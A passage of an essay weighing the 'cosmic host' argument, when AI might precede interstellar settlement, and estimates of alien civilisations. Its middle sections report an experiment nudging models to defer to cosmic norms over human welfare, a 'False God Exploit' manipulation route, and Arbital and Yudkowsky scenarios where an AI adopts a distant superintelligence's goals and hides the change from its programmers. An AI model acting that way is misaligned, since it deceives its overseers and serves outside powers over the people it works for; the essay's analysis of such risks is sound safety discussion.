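The most detailed response, *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), breaks the argument into five assumptions, each depending on the ones before. The argument assumes that advanced minds are rational in some sense we would recognise, that some of them can coordinate over vast distances, that these also have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, that those preferences give us a reason to act, and that a superintelligence could discover them. Even if each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being right given the earlier ones, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that all five were right would be about 17 per cent.

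Several steps in this argument look weak. Advanced civilisations may have no interest in what others do. They might merge into their surroundings, as the novelist Stanisław Lem imagined, or stay dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computation becomes more efficient. A rule that a vastly stronger power can impose with almost no effort is domination, and calling it a norm adds nothing. Humanity would still have a prudential reason to obey, but a much weaker moral one.

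Even a superintelligence might be unable to discover the norms by thought alone. Whether a host exists is partly a question of fact, and settling it might take a detected signal or physical evidence that we live in a simulation. The same response calls Bostrom's humility sensible but, without that knowledge, "practically weak", since nobody can follow a rule unless they know what it requires.

People have tried to guess which norms older powers might follow. The response proposes a minimal set that includes keeping one's beliefs accurate, giving some moral weight to every being that can be harmed, and avoiding irreversible decisions. Andrew Critch reaches similar conclusions in *Acausal normalcy*. He argues that civilisations that can't communicate would find it wasteful to simulate one another in detail, and would do better to reason about which rules almost everyone could accept. Respect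 for boundaries is a good candidate, because every living thing has some boundary between itself and the rest of the world. For example, aliens should get our consent before visiting us, and we should get theirs before visiting them.

These guesses are close to ordinary decency, so if they are right, the cosmic host adds little to what a careful developer would already want from an AI. The idea matters only where the host's norms differ from human ones, which is also where we are least able to check them. Critch also doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms, and does not regard them as a solution to AI safety.

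### Deferring to the wrong masters

Wei Dai, commenting on Critch's essay, points out that if most civilisations lose control of their AI, most minds in the universe may be unaligned AIs. Deferring to the majority would then mean deferring to the kind of mind that alignment research is meant to prevent. Bostrom's examples don't remove this worry, because an immigrant may have a duty to obey mildly harmful laws, but hardly monstrous ones.

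*What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests deferring only a little at first, by giving cosmic norms a small weight among an AI's other values and raising it as the AI gains evidence that the norms exist and learns what they contain. This protects people for as long as the AI judges the evidence well. It also leaves the AI open to manipulation, since anyone who could convince it that they spoke for the host would gain power over it.

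Google's Gemini itself raised that danger, under the name "False God Exploit", in conversations recorded for *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026). This follow-up tested whether the AI models of the time could be persuaded to defer to cosmic norms. Each model read 30 invented dilemmas and chose between answers that prioritised human welfare, the reduction of suffering or cosmic norms. With no special instructions, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic-norms answer in 18 per cent of cases, and the Claude Opus models tested did so in 3 to 7 per cent.

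The models then received a long statement of principles written on the assumption that a host was 90 per cent likely to exist. Gemini's figure rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3. Gemini's rise was larger, at 25 points, after it read principles that never mentioned aliens or simulations and dealt only with choosing policies that would work well if many similar agents adopted them. Most results rest on three runs, and prompting a model is much weaker than training it. Still, the results suggest that builders who wanted a deferential AI would have to make it so deliberately.

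### Minds an AI perhaps should not think about

An AI that can bargain with distant minds by modelling them may also be vulnerable to their threats. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on a website that explained AI alignment, advises building the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. To predict a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, an AI might have to run something close to a working copy of it, which could then escape. The AI might conclude that a distant paperclip maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. It might also create conscious beings by simulating an alien civilisation, and harm them.

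Yudkowsky describes a subtler attack in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Suppose an AI aims to do what its programmers really want, and identifies them as whoever is causing the commands it receives. A distant superintelligence could run 999 simulated copies of this AI, each given the same commands by simulated programmers. If the AI cannot tell which of the thousand it is, it will conclude that it is almost certainly a copy and that its commands really come from the superintelligence. It may then start serving the superintelligence's wishes on Earth.

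The attacker might not need to run any copies. The harm comes from what the AI on Earth believes, so the AI only has to expect that somebody would run them. The attack works only if the AI reasons about what causes its experiences, expects distant minds to care what happens here and to take its reasoning into account when they choose, and has goals that depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. Removing any one of these conditions would block the attack.

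In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found the fear of simulated hostile minds unconvincing. He argued that an AI with enough computing power to simulate such minds would already be thinking about how to think, and that developers would in any case need to make sure it could judge its own weaknesses. He added that warnings like this one make AI safety look foolish. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in a powerful but deliberately restrained AI, which might contain a smaller hostile mind without that restraint.

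Critch thinks people frighten themselves by imagining a single cruel trading partner, when an AI could ask what civilisations in general would accept and refuse to deal with the rest. A robust AI might well manage that. But the first one may not be robust, in which case Bostrom's advice to respect the wishes of other minds conflicts with Arbital's advice not to think about them. The best way to follow both is in sequence. An early, limited AI would not think about aliens, and a later one would do so only if people had good reason to trust its values. Following that order takes time, which is another reason not to hurry.

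### Warning the neighbours about us

If older powers exist, the newcomer may endanger them rather than the reverse. In *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025), James Miller and Alexey Turchin propose a broadcast advising listeners not to run any program or build any machine described in a signal from Earth until they have verified that no misaligned AI controls the planet.

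Miller and Turchin expect a warning to aliens to help mainly by influencing the AI. An AI deciding whether to seize control weighs the risk of failure against how much it could gain by spreading, and it may gain less if aliens have been warned. The message would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give even a paperclip maximiser some reason to keep people alive. Miller and Turchin admit that the project would look strange enough to damage the reputation of AI safety, and that aliens might distrust Earth's later messages even if its AI turned out well.

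They suggest using existing transmitters, such as NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, or a radar like the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. A reader asked how much energy it would take to broadcast in all directions and still stand out from the background noise. Miller and Turchin propose aiming at particular targets, which needs far less energy, but the distances are still a problem. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) and *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculate how far away a civilisation with telescopes like ours could detect such signals. The last row applies the second paper's formula to a wider signal.

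| Signal from Earth | Greatest distance for detection |
|---|---|
| Typical Deep Space Network transmission | About 23 light-years |
| Deep Space Network at its highest power, with a very narrow signal and a more sensitive receiver | 65 light-years |
| Arecibo radar, with a signal 0.01 hertz wide | 12,000 light-years |
| Arecibo radar, with a signal 10 hertz wide, like the message it sent in 1974 | About 2,100 light-years |

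A wider signal can carry information faster, but it is harder to pick out from the noise. Miller and Turchin would aim at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. The required power grows with the square of the distance, so a message like the one from 1974 would have to be about 1.4 million times as powerful for a receiver like ours to detect it there. Aliens could instead detect a weaker message with a bigger receiver, one with a collecting area of about 45,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Denmark. An advanced civilisation could presumably build this, but it would also have to point the receiver at the right spot at the right moment.

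They chose such a remote target partly because distant aliens would have longer to prepare. That holds if the AI travels by ship, since a probe moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light would reach Andromeda about 280,000 years after the warning. But Miller and Turchin expect the AI to spread by radio. The gap between the warning and a radio attack would be the same at any distance, perhaps a few years, because both signals travel at the speed of light. Even if the AI came by ship, the warning would help stop it only where those who heard it had built defences.

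They dismiss the fear that a message would attract attackers. Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone capable of harming us probably already knows about the planet. They add that humanity will almost certainly have a superintelligence to defend it before anyone can respond. But the message is meant as a warning in case that superintelligence is misaligned, and a misaligned superintelligence would have no interest in defending us.

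## Whether interstellar expansion could come before advanced AI

People can settle the stars before building advanced AI only if settling them doesn't require such AI. Faster engines would get a ship to another star in a reasonable time, but the ship would also have to keep working for decades or longer with nobody to send spare parts. It would then have to build mines, power stations and factories from whatever it finds.

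Engineers have barely begun to work on long voyages without repairs. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probe Prospects for ESA Technologies* (2022) lists the requirements for one proposed mission. The spacecraft must last at least 50 years and still be able to communicate at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is less than half a per cent of the way to Proxima Centauri.

### Which jobs need which kind of machine

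In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the engineer Andreas Hein and the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter sort possible missions by what the machines on board would have to do alone, and describe four types of probe.

| Type | What it does without help | AI it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Fixes faults, enters orbit and carries out a science plan written on Earth | Close to what spacecraft already use |
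| Philosopher | Forms and tests its own hypotheses, and may build smaller probes or copies of itself | Able to learn from surroundings nobody foresaw |
| Founder | Finds raw materials, then designs, builds and tests a habitat for people | Broad ability at or above human level |
| Ambassador | Does a Philosopher's science and also talks to aliens | Skilled at language and social judgement |

Only a Founder leaves a human settlement behind. Hein and Baxter think specialised AI could handle most of the other work. Near-term machines could probably mine an asteroid and make simple girders from it. Building a habitat is much harder, because complicated systems fail in ways their designers did not expect. Somebody then has to improvise, and the people inside cannot survive many mistakes. Hein's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) likewise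 suggests that building infrastructure from local material might require an AI as general as a human mind.

The claim that industry in space needs only factory-level automation is weaker at interstellar distances. When a machine on the Moon gets stuck, engineers on Earth can take over within seconds, but a distress signal from Proxima Centauri would take eight and a half years to get a reply.

Hein and Baxter estimate that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would weigh 260 tonnes if built in the 2050s, including 40 tonnes of computers, 100 of solar cells and 100 of radiators to get rid of the heat. Carrying one person between the stars takes roughly 100 tonnes, so they expect the machine to become the lighter option between 2050 and 2060. They assume the AI needs as much computation as a simulated brain, and the ship would be smaller if it needed less. Their design switches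 off the main computer between stars, where it has no power source, so simpler machines would have to do any repairs there.

### Sending people instead

Advanced AI is not strictly necessary for interstellar expansion, because a human crew could supply the judgement that the machines lack. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a ship carrying couples, life support, a large library and a factory would already count as a self-replicating probe. It would weigh thousands of tonnes, but nothing in physics rules it out.

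The difficulty is keeping the crew alive. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) reports that experiments with sealed ecosystems have repeatedly run into problems. A person in an industrialised country typically depends on 3 to 10 hectares of land. The International Space Station has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747, has cost around $150 billion and still relies on deliveries from Earth.

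Frozen embryos would weigh far less than adults, but machines would then have to raise the first generation. Hein and Baxter doubt that anyone understands child development well enough to leave it to machines. A mission carrying embryos would therefore need more capable AI than one carrying adults.

### Once factories run themselves

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* treats an AI-run industry in space as the threshold for expansion. A civilisation reaches it when, away from its home planet, it can:

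- manage long operations with AI and without constant supervision
- build and repair things with robots
- turn local ice, metals and soil into supplies
- make at least some critical components
- keep computers running for centuries
- launch probes with a fair chance of reaching nearby stars.

The paper gives a rough guess of 50 to 200 years for humanity to reach this point if AI and robotics keep improving. Energy is not the main obstacle for small probes. Accelerating 10 kilograms to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes at least 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in about half a day.

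Because the definition includes AI, the paper cannot show that human crews would fail without it. It also allows for expansion before superintelligence, since keeping a mine running may take a much less capable AI. But that order would depend on AI progress stopping, or on people stopping it, between those two levels.

Armstrong and Sandberg show how quickly expansion might follow full automation. They assume people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. In their scenario, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and take the planet apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and the factories take five years to turn that material into working collectors.

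On these figures, a collector gathers enough energy in about three days to lift the raw material for another of the same size. The factories therefore limit how fast the swarm grows, which is several hundredfold in each five-year cycle. Mercury is used up after 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

The swarm then powers the launches. A self-copying machine travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 760 million galaxies. If each machine weighs 30 grams and brakes with a fusion rocket, sending two to every one of those galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. If each weighs 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the same launches would take 11,400 years of that output. With either machine, reaching only the nearest stars would need a tiny fraction of this energy.

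Nobody knows how to build the 30-gram replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg justify partly by comparing it to an acorn. The astronomer David Kipping, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), warns that assumptions about advanced technology often age poorly. But even the heavier version supports the view that advanced AI would come first, because nobody could take Mercury apart without full automation. Once that existed, the remaining steps might take decades.

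### The two timetables in late 2026

AI is improving measurably within months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks are in software. That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), puts it at 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. It doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, by late 2028 AI would manage tasks that take a person a full working year.

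OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a similar date, aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. We can't infer from either date when a robot could run a mine on an unfamiliar world. That may be much harder than writing software, though an automated researcher could work on the problem too.

Spaceflight is advancing more slowly than AI. Even Musk expects a city on Mars to take more than twenty years. In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave only a 1 per cent chance that a government agency would begin a crewed mission beyond the Moon before 2030. Some of the most ambitious plans for lunar industry are also meant to support AI. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry*, SpaceX presented a data-centre satellite in June 2026, and the long-term vision includes making solar panels and radiators on the Moon for many more such satellites.

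An interstellar probe could launch before superintelligence is developed, but it would not establish a settlement. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) describes a proposal to launch a one-kilogram payload towards Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, by the end of 2029. An AI system found the trajectory, which uses repeated passes near the Sun to reach 23.64 kilometres per second. The voyage would take more than 70,000 years, and the craft would lose power once it left the solar system.

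In 2025, Stone quoted a median forecast of 2248 for the first interstellar mission. The figure probably comes from the Metaculus question *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time?*, where the median was 2244 in December 2024. The 142 forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of a date before mid-2113 and about a 30 per cent chance of one after 2500. A crew could meet the question's condition by leaving the solar system, without going near another star.

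Forecasters expect machines to leave much earlier. In November 2025, they gave a 10 per cent chance that somebody would launch a self-replicating probe before 2050, on another Metaculus question, Jgalt's *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?* (2020). People who work on interstellar flight differ even more widely about when humans could be sent to another star, from "at least a century" to "never", according to Centauri Dreams.

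The propulsion researcher Marc Millis based a forecast on energy instead. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight in the News* (2012) reports, Millis calculated that a slow ship for 500 people might be possible by about 2200, though it might never reach another star, and that a probe to Alpha Centauri would not be possible until at least 2463. The calculation assumes that energy production follows its past trend and that spaceflight continues to use the same tiny share of that energy. Machines like Armstrong and Sandberg's would make both assumptions false.

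All of these dates are uncertain, and they come from a few forecasters. But advanced AI would have to arrive at least a century later than forecast for interstellar settlement to be likely to come first.

### When to leave

A civilisation that could launch a starship might still do better to wait for a faster one. It may keep postponing its departure because it expects later travellers to overtake earlier ones, a problem Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls the incentive trap. Kennedy showed that there is nevertheless a best time to leave.

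Let *τ*₀ be the length of the voyage at today's speed and *g* the yearly growth in speed. A ship that leaves *t* years from now arrives after

*T* = *t* + *τ*₀ / (1 + *g*)^*t*

Each year of waiting shortens the voyage by a fraction of about *g*, so travellers arrive sooner by waiting only if that saves more than a year. At 1 per cent growth, a year's wait takes about ten years off a 1,000-year voyage but only half a year off a 50-year one. Travellers therefore arrive earliest if they leave when the voyage would take about 1/*g* years.

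The table starts from the 75,000 years that a ship at Voyager 1's speed would need to reach Proxima Centauri.

| Yearly growth in speed | Best time to leave | Length of voyage | Share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | In about 1,190 years | 200 years | 2% |
| 1.4% | In about 500 years | 72 years | 6% |
| 4.7% | In about 180 years | 22 years | 20% |
| 10% | In about 90 years | 10 years | 40% |

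Kennedy assumed that travel speeds grow by 1.4 per cent a year. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gets 4.7 per cent by drawing a line from the speed of an 1804 steam locomotive to that of Voyager 1. Heller's figure is generous, because the line joins different technologies and recent progress has been much slower. No craft launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster. If Fermi Explorer leaves the solar system around 2043 as planned, it will be 39 per cent faster than Voyager 1, an average increase of half a per cent a year.

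The formula works only at speeds well below that of light. It is already unreliable at 10 per cent growth, and above about 27 per cent the wait it gives would require travelling faster than light. Heller corrects for this by letting the spacecraft's energy grow instead of its speed. The correction hardly changes the answer for a nearby star. If the voyage to Alpha Centauri took 100 years today and speeds doubled every 15 years, the best wait would be 32.8 years, compared with 33.1 under the simple formula.

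Leaving too early delays arrival much more than leaving too late. At 1.4 per cent growth, the first ship to arrive leaves 500 years from now and arrives 72 years later. A ship that leaves 200 years before it arrives almost 900 years after it, while one that leaves a century after it arrives 46 years after it.

### What faster progress does to early ships

If settlers can reach Proxima Centauri in 72 years and travel speeds grow by 1.4 per cent a year, they should leave now rather than wait for faster ships. But if AI then raises the growth rate to 10 per cent, a ship that leaves 20 years later will make the voyage in about ten years and arrive four decades before them. Anyone who expects advanced AI soon therefore has less reason to leave before it is developed.

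Kennedy thought it would be wrong to delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough. As quoted by Centauri Dreams, Kennedy argued that growth comes from many connected fields, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the overall rate by much. This is a good argument against waiting for a breakthrough in propulsion, but a weaker one against waiting for AI, which could speed up research in all of those fields at once.

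Readers of the same article objected that if everyone waits for faster engines, nobody will build or test them. One compared this to computers, where sales of today's slow machines pay for the development of faster ones. The objection is a reason to fly early probes as experiments, but it does not show that early settlers would arrive first.

Later ships can overtake earlier ones only if they leave soon enough, because they cannot exceed the speed of light. A ship travelling at half that speed needs about eight and a half years to reach Proxima Centauri, so even a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would have to leave within about four years to catch it. For a star 100 light-years away, the faster ship could leave almost a century later. So a head start lasts only if the early ships are already very fast or their destination is close.

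This weakens two reasons for leaving early. A country that hoped to claim the nearest stars might find its rivals already there, and settlers fleeing a misaligned AI would be fleeing something that could build faster ships. Kennedy (2013) expects the problem to push societies into competition, because only the first arrivals can count on a return on their investment.

Early ships would matter most if progress at home stopped. Kennedy observed that travellers who left too early and still found their destination empty would know that growth had slowed or ended, since no faster ship had overtaken them. If a war had caused this, they might be the only survivors. So an early ship could be worth sending as insurance, even though people expect later ships to overtake it. It would still have to found a settlement that could survive without Earth, and Hein and Baxter think this is the task for which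 a mission needs the most capable AI.

### What would put the stars first

A long halt to AI development could reverse the expected order. The six-month pauses that Bostrom compared would make no difference. According to the table, a halt would have to last about 180 years at Heller's growth rate, 500 at Kennedy's and well over 1,000 at the recent rate. Settlers who accepted a 200-year voyage could leave after about 430 years at Kennedy's rate. The halt might slow progress in spaceflight, since engineers already use AI to design missions.

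AI progress might instead stall without anyone stopping it, at a point where AI can run factories but is well short of superintelligence. METR's figures show no sign of this yet. A sudden advance in propulsion would be of limited help. The laser-driven sails that Heller considers could reach Alpha Centauri in about 20 years, but they weigh a few grams and could not carry a crew or a factory. They could start a settlement only if somebody had built a self-copying machine even lighter than Armstrong and Sandberg's.

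People who wanted to halt AI development to settle space first would also have to decide which AI to allow. A complete ban would leave the work to human crews, who would depend on unreliable life support. If the rules allowed machines that could build a habitat unaided at another star, inspectors would have to make sure nobody used the same machines to develop a superintelligence on Earth.

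## How likely an encounter is, and when

People who want advanced AI as a defence expect humanity to meet other intelligences, and their advice to hurry makes sense only if that could happen soon. There is little evidence about whether or when it will. Astronomers know of one inhabited planet and have seen no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. From these two facts, some researchers infer that we may well be alone in the observable universe, and others that expanding civilisations already hold nearly half of it.

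### Why best guesses mislead

Researchers who use the Drake equation usually multiply their best guesses for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this makes our failure to detect other civilizations look far more surprising than it is.

Suppose it is equally likely that galaxies like ours contain 200 civilisations on average or that only one such galaxy in 10,000 contains any. We then have about a 50 per cent chance of having no neighbours in the galaxy, even though the two estimates average about 100 and a galaxy drawn from a population that really averaged 100 civilisations would almost never be empty.

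Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which nine factors are multiplied together, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100. The chance that it has none is e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the galaxies were empty. A few low draws can make the product tiny, and a calculation that uses only the middle values leaves out that possibility.

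The real factors are much more uncertain. Astronomers know the rate at which stars form to within about a factor of ten, but nobody knows how often chemistry produces life. The paper represents this ignorance with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. On these assumptions, the mean number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The assumptions also give a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Combining values from earlier published estimates instead gives 30 and 10 per cent.

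The estimated chances of being alone depend mostly on the range of 50 orders of magnitude for how easily life starts. They are still 41 and 32 per cent when every other factor is set to its most optimistic published value. The argument for such a wide range is that the odds of molecules assembling by chance fall exponentially with the size of the assembly, so a modest uncertainty about the size becomes an enormous one about the odds. Evidence that life starts easily on wet, rocky planets would greatly narrow the range, although later steps, such as the appearance of a genetic code like ours, could also be very improbable.

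### What the silence adds

These percentages do not yet take account of the empty sky. Sandberg and colleagues worked out how several kinds of evidence would change them.

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
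| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Searches for signals have covered too little of the galaxy to change the estimated chance of an encounter much. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) considers civilisations that transmit continuously towards stars like the Sun. About 200,000 old, single, Sun-like stars lie within 650 light-years of us, and existing surveys may already have ruled out such a transmitter at all of them. But the Milky Way has about 20 billion stars of this kind. Even if a perfect search of the nearby ones found nothing, there could still be up to about 300,000 transmitting civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy.

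The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, because one civilisation could cross the galaxy in perhaps ten million years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old. But this absence is evidence only if civilisations tend to settle other stars and we would recognise the result. The gap between 53 and 99.6 per cent therefore comes largely from uncertainty about how aliens behave.

Because the origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, the silence enormously lowers the estimate for that factor but barely changes the estimate of how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Great Filter is probably behind us and that the silence gives little reason to expect human extinction. This would change if scientists could reduce the uncertainty in the early factors to about seven orders of magnitude.

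Other arguments that infer short lifetimes from the silence have the same weakness as Garrett's. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) limits the average civilisation's lifetime to about 5,000 years, but only by assuming that habitable planets readily produce intelligence and that no more than about one civilisation exists at a time. It adds that civilisations lasting up to 100,000 years might exist at the same time without finding each other.

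A more hopeful estimate treats humanity as a positive result in a counting experiment. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of finding even one. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) therefore takes 0.051 as a lower limit, and gives a 97.6 per cent chance that the number is above one. But people can only do this count from an inhabited planet, and in a large enough universe, somebody will be there to do it however rare life is.

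### Civilisations that expand

Quiet civilisations are hard to count because they could be almost anywhere without our knowing. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) focuses on civilisations that would be hard to miss, using a model with only three parameters. These "grabby" civilisations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold and stop others from arising there.

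One is a power, *n*, that describes how quickly the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. It comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's "hard steps" model. Suppose life has to pass several steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance that a planet gets through all *n* steps by time *T* is then proportional to

*T*^*n*

With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them. On the few planets that do, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Earth's habitable period will last about 5.4 billion years in total, so *n* steps would be about 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years apart. The 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about twelve. The model uses six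 as its middle estimate.

Another number, estimated from the present date, sets how common grabby civilisations are. Humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years, so if nothing is special about our place and time, today's date is a fair sample of the dates at which such civilisations start. This holds even if our descendants choose to stay at home.

The last number is the speed of expansion. We see no alien civilizations in the sky, and Hanson and colleagues infer from this that the speed is more than half that of light.

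### Why our date might be evidence

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support life, the hard steps make those planets by far the most likely places for intelligence to evolve, mostly in the distant future. With six hard steps, and some planets habitable for over a trillion years, humanity would be among the first 1 per cent of civilisations ever to appear. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity would be in roughly the first 10 per cent.

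Grabby civilisations would explain why we seem to have arisen so early. If they soon fill the universe, no civilisation can arise in empty space afterwards, so any that finds itself in empty space, as we do, must be early.

If the fitted numbers are right, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. About one appears per million galaxies, most of which are much smaller than ours, and each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density used in the model, neighbouring civilisations are very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expand too, they will probably meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives two of the cases that Hanson and colleagues simulated.

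| Chance of having met another civilisation | *n* = 6, expansion at half the speed of light | *n* = 12, expansion at three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Within 19 million years | Within 6 million years |
| 25% | Within 490 million years | Within 190 million years |
| 75% | Within 2.2 billion years | Within 880 million years |

The model also gives little reason to expect quieter neighbours. Suppose that grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones that last a million years each, and that *n* is six. For our galaxy to have had even one other civilisation in its history, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet ones for every grabby one. To expect one there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million. If we do have company in the Milky Way, then, almost no civilisation at our stage is likely to go on to spread through space, which would bode badly for humanity.

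### Why fast expanders are hard to see coming

Grabby civilisations could hold nearly half of the universe without astronomers having noticed any, because a fast expander would already have reached most of the places from which it would be visible.

The physicist S. Jay Olson's earlier models, which resemble the grabby model, make this easy to calculate. Olson ties the appearance of civilisations to the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of several billion years for evolution, and leaves out the hard steps. In Olson and Ord's version, *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), every civilisation expands at the same fraction *v* of the speed of light. Of all the starting places and times from which a civilisation's light would have reached Earth by now, a share *v*³ would also have given the civilisation itself time to arrive.

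| Speed of expansion | Already here | Visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

We could only have evolved in a place that no grabby civilisation had reached. Such civilisations would be visible from many of these places if they expanded slowly, but from few if they expanded quickly. Hanson and colleagues find that our failure to see any is strong evidence against expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light, unless the changes that grabby civilisations make are too subtle for astronomers to have recognised.

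A civilisation expanding at 90 per cent of light speed would be visible for only the last tenth of its journey to us. If it started 100 million light-years away, its ships would arrive 11 million years after its first light. At 99 per cent of light speed, they would arrive one million years after it. So if astronomers would recognise such a civilisation and see none, any that started 100 million or more light-years away is probably at least a million years from reaching us.

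Soares guesses, by similar reasoning, that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away. They probably don't have a head start longer in years than their distance in light-years, because we would then see them or they would be here. A neighbour within 100 million light-years would therefore have to have started at almost the same time as us or later. That would be a coincidence, because evolution elsewhere could easily have run hundreds of millions of years ahead of ours. This argument applies only to aliens who expand quickly and visibly.

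### How much depends on the hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the origin of beings like us may have been more predictable than Carter thought. Conditions on Earth might have held evolution back, in which case our late arrival in the planet's habitable period is weak evidence of how improbable the steps were. If the steps were not hard, long-lived planets lose much of their advantage in producing intelligent life, and humanity no longer looks so early.

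The grabby argument also uses two different comparison groups. It compares Earth with planets that are habitable for about as long to estimate *n*, but compares us with civilisations on all planets, including those orbiting the longest-lived stars, to show that humanity is early. If both comparisons used only planets like Earth, the date of our appearance would not be especially surprising.

A simpler calculation avoids both problems. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) assumes only that something that spreads by itself, such as a self-replicating probe, occasionally appears and makes the galaxies it reaches unable to produce new observers. The model's inputs are how often such things appear, how fast they spread and when they could first appear. If they could appear from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one for every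 million galaxies would have been enough to fill half of the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one for every billion galaxies would have been enough.

This supports the view that aggressive expanders are extremely rare, whether or not evolution involves hard steps, but it does not show when we would meet one. If they appear at a thousandth of the rate that would half-fill the universe, the universe is nearly empty and we may never meet anybody, while if they appear at close to that rate, much of it is already taken. The universe goes from nearly empty to nearly full over a fairly narrow range of rates, so without another argument it would be a coincidence for us to be in the middle of that range.

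### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

That other argument has to come from anthropic reasoning, which is inference from the fact that we exist. Philosophers disagree about the right rule for such inference, and the two main candidates lead to very different answers here.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, such as members of civilisations at our stage. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers in our situation.

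Under self-indication, our existence is evidence that civilisations are common, but the empty space around us limits how common expanders can be. In Kipping's model, let λ be the rate at which expanders appear, and assume that civilisations like ours appear in proportion to it. The fraction of the universe still open is e^(−*k*λ), where *k* depends on the speed and the starting date. The number of civilisations in our position is then proportional to

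λ × e^(−*k*λ)

This is largest when *k*λ = 1, where expanders have filled 63 per cent of the universe. At a lower rate fewer civilisations appear, and at a higher rate they have too little room. The rule therefore favours a partly filled universe, which would otherwise look like a coincidence.

Self-sampling does not favor universes merely because they contain more observers. If our only evidence is that we live in an unfilled region, any universe with at least one such region is consistent with it. The grabby aliens argument implicitly uses self-sampling, and bases its conclusion on how early we appeared in the universe's history.

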